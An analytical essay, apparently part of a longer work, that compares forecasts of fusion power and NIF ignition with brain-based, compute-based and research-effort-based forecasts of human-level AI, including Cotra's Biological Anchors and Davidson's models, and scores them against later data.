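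Congress adopted the goal, but the government did not provide the money to meet it, as Stephen Dean, who chaired the planning group, recounts in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. President Carter signed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act in October 1980, which called for what Dean describes as a "$20 billion, 20 year" effort. The energy crisis was ending, the incoming Reagan administration had other priorities, and the government never carried out the Act. Budgets fell through the 1980s and 1990s, and the United States built no major new machine of the planned sequence after the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor. The Department of Energy (1985) explained in its plan that energy and economic circumstances had changed, and that priorities had to change with them.

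Actual funding fell far short of the plan. For 1986, the plan required $794 million on Logic III and $506 million on Logic II, both in 1978 dollars. According to OTA, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the program received $361.5 million that year, in dollars worth less than those of 1978. That was well below Logic II, which left only the path on which a working reactor might never arrive. By 1998, when the Logic III reactor should have started, the government's fusion energy office was receiving $232 million a year, according to *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*. The US spent a total of $12.9 billion on magnetic fusion up to 2000, in 1992 dollars. Logic III alone required more than that in 1978 dollars, which were worth more.

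The forecast that a demonstration fusion reactor would operate by about 1998 depended on the budget following a particular path. The budget didn't follow that path, so the forecast was never tested, although critics of fusion often treat the absence of a reactor in 1998 as a failed prediction. The later history of fusion gives some reason to suspect that the plan was far too optimistic, but the missing reactor isn't evidence of that. Fusion's supporters also can't claim that the plan was sound and lacked only money.

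To get an ordinary forecast from a conditional one, a forecaster has to add the chance of each funding path:

P(reactor by 2000) = sum over all paths of P(path) × P(reactor by 2000, given that path)

Suppose that someone in 1976 saw a 25% chance that fusion funding would follow Logic III or a faster path, a 60% chance that such a path would deliver by 2000, and no chance that a slower one would. Their forecast for fusion by 2000 would have been 15%, even though they mostly trusted ERDA's engineers. Input-based forecasts of AI also depend on funding. If investment collapsed, a missed date would not show whether the compute requirement was right.

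### Ignition at the National Ignition Facility

The government did fund a different fusion machine, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, so the forecast for it can be checked against the outcome. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, which converts the light to X-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel inside. The milestone is ignition, the point at which the fuel releases more energy than the lasers deliver.

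NIF ran late and over budget from the start. *National Ignition Facility* (2000), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, put the laser six years behind schedule and more than $1 billion over its first estimates. The laboratory finished it in 2009. In 2010 the auditors called the target of ignition by late that year "unlikely", according to Laser Focus World's *New US GAO report criticizes NIF program*. By then managers had moved the end of the ignition experiments to September 2012, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). NIF had not achieved ignition by that date either.

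The Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012), dated two months before the deadline for ignition, explains why the National Ignition Facility (NIF) missed it. The laser worked superbly, but computer simulations had wrongly predicted that the existing capsule designs would ignite or come close. The capsule's outer shell mixed into the fuel at lower speeds than expected, and pressure in the fuel was a third to a half of what ignition required. NIF's measured index of progress, which would equal 1 for a shot that released one megajoule of fusion energy, stood at 0.1. The outside reviewers correctly called ignition by the end of 2012 "highly unlikely". Several of them thought it might come within a few years, but it took longer.

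Opinion had swung the other way by 2016, when the agency responsible for NIF wrote in a review that the question was "if" the machine could reach ignition, not when, and set 2020 as the date for finding out. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) quotes the physicist Stephen Bodner, who considered himself vindicated. He had argued in 1995 that instabilities would prevent the symmetrical implosions that ignition needs.

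Six years later, on 5 December 2022, NIF achieved ignition. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, according to Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022). That was ten years and two months after the 2012 deadline. The forecast failed at the step from a finished machine to a working result, where it relied on simulations that nobody had been able to check at that scale. A lack of money does not explain the miss, because construction alone cost $1.4 billion more than the 1997 estimate. Bodner identified real obstacles early but was wrong to think they were permanent.

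Correctly predicting the date of ignition would have helped little in predicting the date of fusion power. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reports that researchers at Livermore had hoped to follow ignition with commercial electricity in the 2020s. But NIF's lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each two-megajoule shot, so the record shot released energy equal to about 1% of the electricity it used. In the American Institute of Physics's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, calls laser fusion energy achievable but "very distant". The first aim of the Department of Energy's 2024 fusion strategy, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, is still to close the scientific and technical gaps that stand in the way of a pilot plant.

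## The brain's computing power as a yardstick, from Moravec to Biological Anchors

Nobody could measure how general intelligence improves with faster machines the way Thompson did for chess, so from the 1970s onwards some forecasters started from the one working example, the human brain. They estimated how many operations it performs each second and asked when computers would match it at an affordable price. Later forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train a machine to match the brain, which is harder to estimate and gives a much larger number.

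### Moravec and the retina

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was writing programs that judged depth from pairs of camera images. His mainframe performed about a million operations a second, far too few to do this in real time. Most AI researchers thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked only theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls his adviser John McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

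Moravec first compared switching events in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performs about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what his computer could do. The price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold every decade. In 1974 he suggested that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million cheap processors within about ten years. No such project followed. By the end of the decade his estimate was about twenty years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

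For his 1988 book *Mind Children* he found a better method. The retina does a known job, detecting edges and movement, and robot vision programs do much the same job at a known cost. An online extract from his later book *Robot*, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gives the arithmetic:

1 million detections × 100 instructions each × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

In 1988 he scaled this up to the whole brain by neuron count, which gave 10¹³ operations a second. In *Robot* he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so his estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

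Moravec based his dates on the falling price of computing. In 1988 he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030, which was a hundred times as much computing per dollar by much the same date, because prices had fallen faster in the 1990s. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010 on supercomputers and by 2030 on personal computers. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

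The 2010 forecast failed, and slow hardware doesn't explain why. Several supercomputers passed 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s, though Moravec noted that roboticists could not use them. He had argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI improves at the rate researchers get faster machines. In an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose machines mattered. If it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Hanson's question points to a weakness in Moravec's method, which estimated the machine's power but not the work of finding a program to run on it.

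### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil, who had closely predicted the date of the chess match, estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. According to Erdil, Kurzweil combined this figure with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. He has kept that date for more than 25 years. In 2002 he also helped specify a test for it, a version of the Turing test in which three judges must tell an AI from three human contestants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that in 2024 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an 80% chance of an AI passing this test in 2029.

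Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He explained his reasoning at the end of 2009 in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The speed of the fastest supercomputers had grown exponentially for decades, and he projected that it would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AI back any longer. He thought the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms, and he drew on neuroscience to answer it. The brain seemed to learn from rewards by a method that computer scientists already used. Neuroscientists understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that machine-learning research would produce systems able to fill its role within ten years. His most likely year for human-level AI was 2025, his average was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018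 to 2036.

Carl Shulman, commenting under the post, asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when people who knew as much about AI and neuroscience disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had roughly similar estimates, but admitted that he had quite likely selected them. Leaving only 10% for all other dates was overconfident for a forecast that depended on discoveries nobody had made.

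Legg's hardware forecast was about two years early. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard test, did so in 2022. The year he considered most likely for human-level AI has also passed. In a later interview he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and expected full AGI three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

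As of December 2026, both men's main dates are still in the future. The blogger Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and their dates fall near the early end of that range. Forecasts of human-level AI within thirty years were unusual around 2000, so it is an achievement that these dates still look plausible a quarter of a century later.

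### The forecasts that people forget

The AI Futures Project finds the record of these brain-based forecasts "surprisingly good" and names Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg. But people remember the forecasts that have not yet failed. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good made a similar argument from an estimate of the brain's size and the long trend towards smaller components. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, he projected an "intelligent machine" in 1993, give or take ten years, but that range ended in 2003 without one.

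| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Date for human-level AI or the hardware for it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1970 | none given (10¹² neurons) | 1993, ± 10 years | Missed |
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² | About 1984, given an Apollo-scale project | Condition never met |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² | About 2000, given a weapons-scale effort | Condition never met |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | 2010, on supercomputers | Missed |
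| Moravec, 1998–99 | 10¹⁴ | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁶ | 2029 | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | none given | 2028 on average | Open |

Moravec's forecasts from the 1970s, like the dates in the 1976 fusion plan, depended on funding that nobody provided, so they are untested. The estimates of the brain's speed in the table span four orders of magnitude. At Moravec's early rate of a hundredfold per decade, that range alone shifts the forecast date by twenty years. A forecaster in 2000 could have defended almost any date in the first half of the twenty-first century by choosing among published estimates.

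A 2014 study by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited by Sarma and colleagues, suggests another reason for caution. It found that experts tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked. If forecasters in every decade do this, those who happen to make their predictions about twenty years before AGI arrives will seem to have predicted it well. Kurzweil, Legg and the later Moravec at least avoided this pattern, since they were looking 27 to 41 years ahead.

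### What it would take to train a brain

Operations per second measure how fast a computer must be to run a finished brain-like system, but training one takes far more computation. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, on the kind of medium-sized computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. Because training needs so much more computation, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, centred her 2020 report on training compute. GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train, and she asked how much more a transformative system would need.

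Her main method assumed that AI developers would train a large neural network of roughly the brain's capacity. She approximated the training compute as

F × H × K × P

F is the computation the network performs per second of its own experience, and P is the number of parameters, the values that training sets. K is the number of training examples per parameter. H, the horizon, is the number of seconds of experience the network needs before it can learn whether it did well. Each example takes F × H units of computation, and there are K × P examples.

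Alexander's walk-through puts F at about 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. If each parameter accounts for about 10 of those FLOP, the network has about 10¹⁵ parameters, thousands of times as many as GPT-3. With one example per parameter and a horizon of one second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. A one-hour horizon multiplies that by 3,600, and a one-year horizon by about 30 million. Nobody knew which horizon a transformative system would need, so Cotra used a short, a medium and a long one. She added three other anchors and gave each a weight.

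| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
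| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | | 10% |

The evolution anchor was the largest, with a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. Over 90% of that computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber other animals. Cotra gave each anchor a range of possible values, and the combined estimate of the computation required spanned many orders of magnitude.

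She then projected how quickly developers would close the gap, using three inputs:

- **Spending.** She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025. After that the amount would double every two years, a growth factor of 1.4 a year, until it reached about 1% of the output of the largest economy.
- **Chip prices.** The cost of a given amount of computing would halve about every two and a half years, a factor of 1.3.
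- **Algorithmic progress.** She expected an improvement of about 30% a year, again a factor of 1.3. She assumed a limit to this improvement, about five orders of magnitude in the case of the evolution anchor.

The three factors multiply to a combined factor of about 2.4 a year. Cotra's model gave roughly a 46% chance that developers could afford the necessary compute by 2050. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050, while Alexander gives 2053, following the model's output.

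The choice of anchor mattered a great deal if one ignored algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* simulated 10,000 paths for the largest training run and got a median of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and 10³⁵ in 2050. The 2030 figure is below the median requirement of all six anchors, and the 2050 figure is enough for three of them. Algorithmic progress therefore had to make up much of the shortfall, although Cotra had studied it least of the inputs.

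### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra assumed that progress would continue at much the same pace until transformative AI arrived. Tom Davidson, who had earlier forecast AGI from research effort alone, dropped that assumption in his 2023 model. In the model, research on chips and algorithms is divided into many tasks, and AI does more of them as effective compute grows. Spending also accelerates once investors see how much AI could earn.

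The most important new number was the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task and the compute needed for one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's best guess was 10,000. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing the gap would take ten years. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected it to take about three years with AI doing part of the research, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later.

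If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a narrower gap makes AGI arrive later, because AI has to come closer to full automation before it can do much of the research. With a wider gap, AI helps with research sooner and AGI arrives earlier, but the period of disruption beforehand is longer.

Davidson still used Cotra's approach to set the requirement at about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. His model moved the median about ten years earlier, to the early 2040s. According to the AI Futures Project, Epoch AI's GATE model, which also uses a brain-based requirement and automated research, gives 2034 with its median settings.

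Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses scaling laws instead of the brain to estimate the training compute needed for transformative AI. Suppose a judge reads text written by either a scientist or a language model. The better the model, the more text the judge needs before being 90% sure which it is. A model's loss, minus the part that no model could remove, measures how much evidence each word provides, so a scaling law can convert training compute into the length of text needed. If that length exceeds a typical scientific paper, Epoch AI treats the model as good enough to automate science. People judge less efficiently than an ideal statistician, so the method includes a "human slowdown factor". Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. It also reports that the dates shift considerably with the slowdown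 factor and the required length, both of which are guesses. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* took its default length from an internal poll, whose 80% range ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments).

### How the growth rates compared with reality

In 2025 John Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with measurements from Epoch AI. Alexander used that work in 2026 to score Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. He found both close on spending and chip prices, which is impressive for forecasts made before the boom in data centres. Epoch AI put the training cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at about $400 million, below Cotra's forecast of $1 billion.

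This conclusion about spending may not hold. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). That spending covers much more than one training run, but it is growing fourfold a year, far faster than doubling every two years.

Neither forecaster allowed for longer training runs, and small errors in the other inputs also led them to underestimate growth. Physical training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, twice the 1.8-fold growth that Cotra's factors for spending and price imply. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI measured at about 200% a year (a factor of 3) rather than the forecast 30%. Effective compute therefore grew about 10.7-fold a year.

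Alexander gives the forecast growth rate as 3.6-fold a year, but this looks like a slip, since 3.6 is the measured growth of physical compute in the same comparison. Davidson's original settings gave about 2.5, the rate the forecasters used. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, 22 years at 3.6-fold, and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

The table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, sets the requirement at 10³⁵ and changes one growth rate at a time.

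| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute a year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Measured algorithmic progress, other inputs as forecast | 5.8 | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured physical compute, algorithmic progress as forecast | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Both as measured | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The first row matches Cotra's median partly by luck, because her forecast had spending rising quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterward. Still, the calculation shows how much of the miss came from growth rates. Alexander attributes most of the miss to algorithmic progress and thinks that correcting that error alone would have brought the forecast very close. In this simple calculation, the error in physical compute mattered nearly as much.

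Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030. Alexander attributes the change to the new growth rates, but by themselves they moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Given Davidson's gap, that implied a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude lower than before. The 2030 date therefore relies on a new guess about the compute requirement as well as on better data.

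### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on the other main parts of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks designed between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

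She then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers had worked directly on the image benchmark but could not yet work directly on a transformative system. Such a system might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. With the 68% figure unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 3.2-fold a year and closed the gap in 24 years, around 2044. Her adjustment added about six years, and the rest of the error came from the source.

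Alexander thinks the benchmark was the problem. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest efficiency gains on it, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve.

The 200% figure may be too high for the purpose, though. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, estimates that changes to the core learning method have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, the rate Cotra chose. This estimate excludes the adoption of the transformer (the network design behind current language models) and a later correction to how developers sized models and data. The essay attributes much of the measured gain to the transformer's advantage over older designs, which grows with scale. Epoch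 AI's method counts that growth as new progress every year, even if nobody improves the algorithm.

As a check, the essay uses the example of nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay estimates that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, fitting the software to the machines 2.5 and better training data 8.

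These shares are guesses by someone who claims no expertise in the subject, but the distinction matters for forecasting. Better data reduces the compute needed just as a better algorithm does, so a forecast should include it, though the improvement may not continue at the same rate. A forecast extrapolated from today's transformers already includes the transformer's growing advantage, so adding it again would make the date too early. If the true rate were 30%, the third row of the table would apply, and the gap would close around 2038.

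### Objections to the method

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's report depended on one or two assumptions, mainly that Moore's law would continue. He also mentioned in passing that its forecast of algorithmic progress, which proved to be the most damaging assumption, relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander replied that chip prices did not matter much in the end, because AI seems likely to reach the required computing power before Moore's law fails, but he accepted the broader criticism.

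Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that the model used fixed values for the price of computing and algorithmic efficiency. Using a range for each would have spread the results over many more dates. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast at less than 10%. She had discussed which parameters mattered most and let readers change them, but few readers would have tried a growth rate of 200% when the report offered 30%.

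Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, whose subtitle calls it "the trick that never works". The essay opens with an imagined argument between Yudkowsky and Moravec about the 2010 forecast. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get a usable computing requirement from biology. He also expected researchers to find new methods whose effects a steady rate of algorithmic progress would not capture. Alexander compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could have built at any price in 1900 but people could build by 1920.

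Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out. The medium-horizon network, which he finds the most plausible, lies near the average, and using it alone barely changes the date. He also says that the choice of horizon matters little over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, but this is hard to accept at Cotra's growth rates. Changing the horizon from one second to one year raises the requirement by 7.5 orders of magnitude, which takes 19 years to cover if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. At 10.7-fold growth it takes about seven years, so the choice of horizon matters less now than it did to a reader in 2020.

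A rebuttal of Alexander's essay, also from 2026, disputes that the errors cancel out. It argues that rough estimates work when each factor is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly offset one another and five such factors leave a total error of between four- and fivefold. But one factor unrelated to the subject can ruin the result, and the rebuttal considers the nematode estimate such a factor because the number of computations in worms has little bearing on how humans came to think. It compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast for next year's growth looks sensible on average because one scenario has the world ending and another has aliens bringing new technology, and argues that there is little reason to trust the middle of a forecast if the process that produced its extremes is unsound.

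The comparison is unfair to the medium-horizon anchor, which Cotra derived separately from a model of how neural networks learn. But another part of her estimate has a similar fault. She judged that the machine learning of 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's observation that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of machine learning. The same reasoning would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, despite enormous improvements in algorithms in between.

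Yudkowsky's second argument was that AI would arrive before 2050 if the existing methods worked quickly, and that if they worked slowly, people would have thirty years to find better ones and probably would. Alexander agrees that a forecast in the 2050s was too late for this reason, and thinks the existing methods did work quickly. Scaling laws have mostly held. The one sharp change he sees since 2020 came around 2024, when AI systems began to use much more computation while answering and their time horizons started to grow faster.

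According to the rebuttal, that change is the kind of new method Yudkowsky had in mind. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 used perhaps 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, little more than twice as much as GPT-4, and much of its improvement came from reasoning longer when it answered. Cotra's model tracks only training compute, so it would have predicted a small improvement. Defenders of the report reply that longer reasoning is a limited source of progress because it soon costs more than hiring a person, while training compute can still grow by orders of magnitude. Neither side disputes that the model left out an important cause of recent progress.

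The rebuttal also insists on scoring the final date, and Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on that measure, but he gave no method that someone else could apply and check. Because Cotra stated her growth rates explicitly, Crox and Alexander could find the errors and measure their effect, and a reader who corrected them in 2023 would have had a much better forecast.

Some critics suspect that Cotra's forecast fell in the 2050s because that was what a respectable grantmaker could publish in 2020, and that with a higher rate of algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else. Alexander doubts this, since the Hernandez and Brown study was almost the only evidence available to her. In August 2022, however, Cotra moved her median to 2040, by her own account mainly after further thought and conversation, with little influence from events. She listed about five changes to the model, and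 none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

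## Counting research effort

Forecasters who base their estimates on the brain have to assume something about how people will build AI. Cotra, for example, assumed that developers would train a neural network of about the brain's size. Other forecasters assume nothing about the design. They count the years, researchers or money that have gone into a field and ask how often that much effort achieves the field's goal.

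### A starting probability from 64 years of failure

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, posed the problem as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year they learn how many researchers and how much compute the field is using, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In 2021, what probability should this person assign to AGI arriving by the end of 2036?

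Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate the chance of AGI by treating each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assuming at the start that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, that gives 1/66 for 2021 and about 20% for the sixteen years through 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since monthly trials raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

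Davidson's remedy was to choose a lower probability, p, for the first trial. A chance of p is what someone would estimate after seeing one success in 1/p observations, so the rule starts with that many imaginary observations, one of them a success. After n real failures there are n + 1/p observations, still with one success, and the chance on the next trial is

1/(n + 1/p)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. Davidson's best guess was 1/300, which gives 1/(64 + 300) = 1/364 for 2021. If that year fails, the chance for 2022 is 1/365, and so on down to 1/379 for 2036. The probability that all sixteen years fail is

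363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. In general, the chance of at least one success in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1/p − 1).

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that a long run of failure can't justify a very low forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have thought from the start that it would take many centuries.

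The estimate therefore depends most on p, which nobody can measure. Davidson looked for comparable cases, starting with 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the bias in a list of successes, he suggested a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to a p of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have roughly a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. Technologies that transformed work and society as much as AGI might are so rare that they point to a p below 1/130. He called all of these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%. Other choices matter less. Counting each failure twice lowers the central figure from 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 4.8%.

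### Researchers and compute as trials

A calendar year is a crude unit of research effort because far more AI research was done in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson's second version counts each 1% increase in cumulative researcher-years as a trial. Ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances, so he used a percentage, expecting each 1% increase to produce roughly as much progress as the last.

He set the first-trial probability, p, so that a field growing at an ordinary rate would get the same answer as before. He took the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014, and the rate for AI to be 11%, based on the growth in published papers. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, so the 64 years of failure become about 159 and the next 16 become about 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 40/(159 + 40 + 299), or 8%. Faster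 growth adds both past failures and future trials, but with p this low the future trials matter more.

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the most compute that anyone has used to develop one system. Davidson took his exchange rate between research and compute from the image-recognition study that Cotra also used, in which efficiency doubled about five and a half times while total researcher-years doubled roughly once. He then assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and that the largest training run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion, which gave probabilities of 7% and 13% respectively. Adding estimates based on the brain and evolution raised his central figure to 15%.

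| What counts as a trial | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate gave each of the three units a starting weight of 30% and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions under which AGI was most likely to have arrived before 2020. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with 1% and 18% as reasonable extremes for 2036.

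The 2036 forecast can't be judged yet, but one of its inputs has already proved too low. The lower spending figure was a cautious guess for 2036, and GPT-4.5 had already cost about four times as much by early 2025.

### What the method leaves out

Davidson's method excludes all evidence of how close AGI is and how fast researchers are approaching it, so his person in isolation never hears about Deep Blue, AlphaGo or GPT-3. He acknowledged that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important. Leaving it out makes the method's near-term probabilities too high, because in 2021 anyone who had used an AI system could see that AGI would not arrive that year. He suggested correcting for this by assuming failure up to 2025, which lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have now passed without AGI, and the method counts them only as failures, even though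 the field advanced from GPT-3 to GPT-5 in that time.

Davidson left this evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting probability that didn't rest on claims such as "we are 40% of the way there", which people find hard to make and harder to agree on. Anyone with evidence about current AI can then adjust the figure. He also said that if people can measure how far they have come towards a goal, as with the number of transistors on a chip, they should extend that trend instead of using this method. In 2021 AI had no widely used general measure of that kind, and METR's time horizon dates from 2025.

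He also defended the assumption of a constant chance per trial. It is plainly unrealistic, since AGI was less likely in 1957 than in 1970, so he tried a model in which several steps have to happen in order. This model gave much lower chances in the first decades, but after about fifty years the two models agreed within a factor of two. The step model includes no information about how many steps remain, so there could be only one left.

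A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's explanation of the report, argued that a "first trial" at building AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, and called the result useless. That seems too harsh, since Davidson publishes the range of answers, but the range is wide and comes from intuitions about which past projects resemble AGI. Another reader, commenting on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to mind reading or a large extension of the human lifespan. Davidson had considered this problem, reasoning that if scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies and he expected fewer than one to be developed every two decades, p could not be much above 1/100 for any of them.

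### Does headcount predict progress?

Counting researcher-years only helps if researchers turn into progress at a predictable rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this across a range of industries, products and firms. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

Nearly everywhere, the number of researchers rose while their productivity fell sharply. Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, as Moore's law predicts, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Semiconductor research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

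A forecaster in 1971 who knew the future headcount exactly, and assumed that each researcher would stay as productive as before, would have predicted that 18 times as many researchers would now double chip density about every six weeks. Extending Moore's law would have given a far better forecast. Improvement continues at a steady rate only if headcount keeps growing, and a forecaster needs to know how much headcount growth each percentage point of improvement requires.

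The economics site Equitable Growth objected to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add vastly more transistors per chip than the first. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asked why the two should take the same effort. Measured in transistors added, each researcher achieves far more than before. The objection is sound, but it matters less for AI forecasting, where the doubling is the natural unit because capability has tended to rise with each multiplication of compute.

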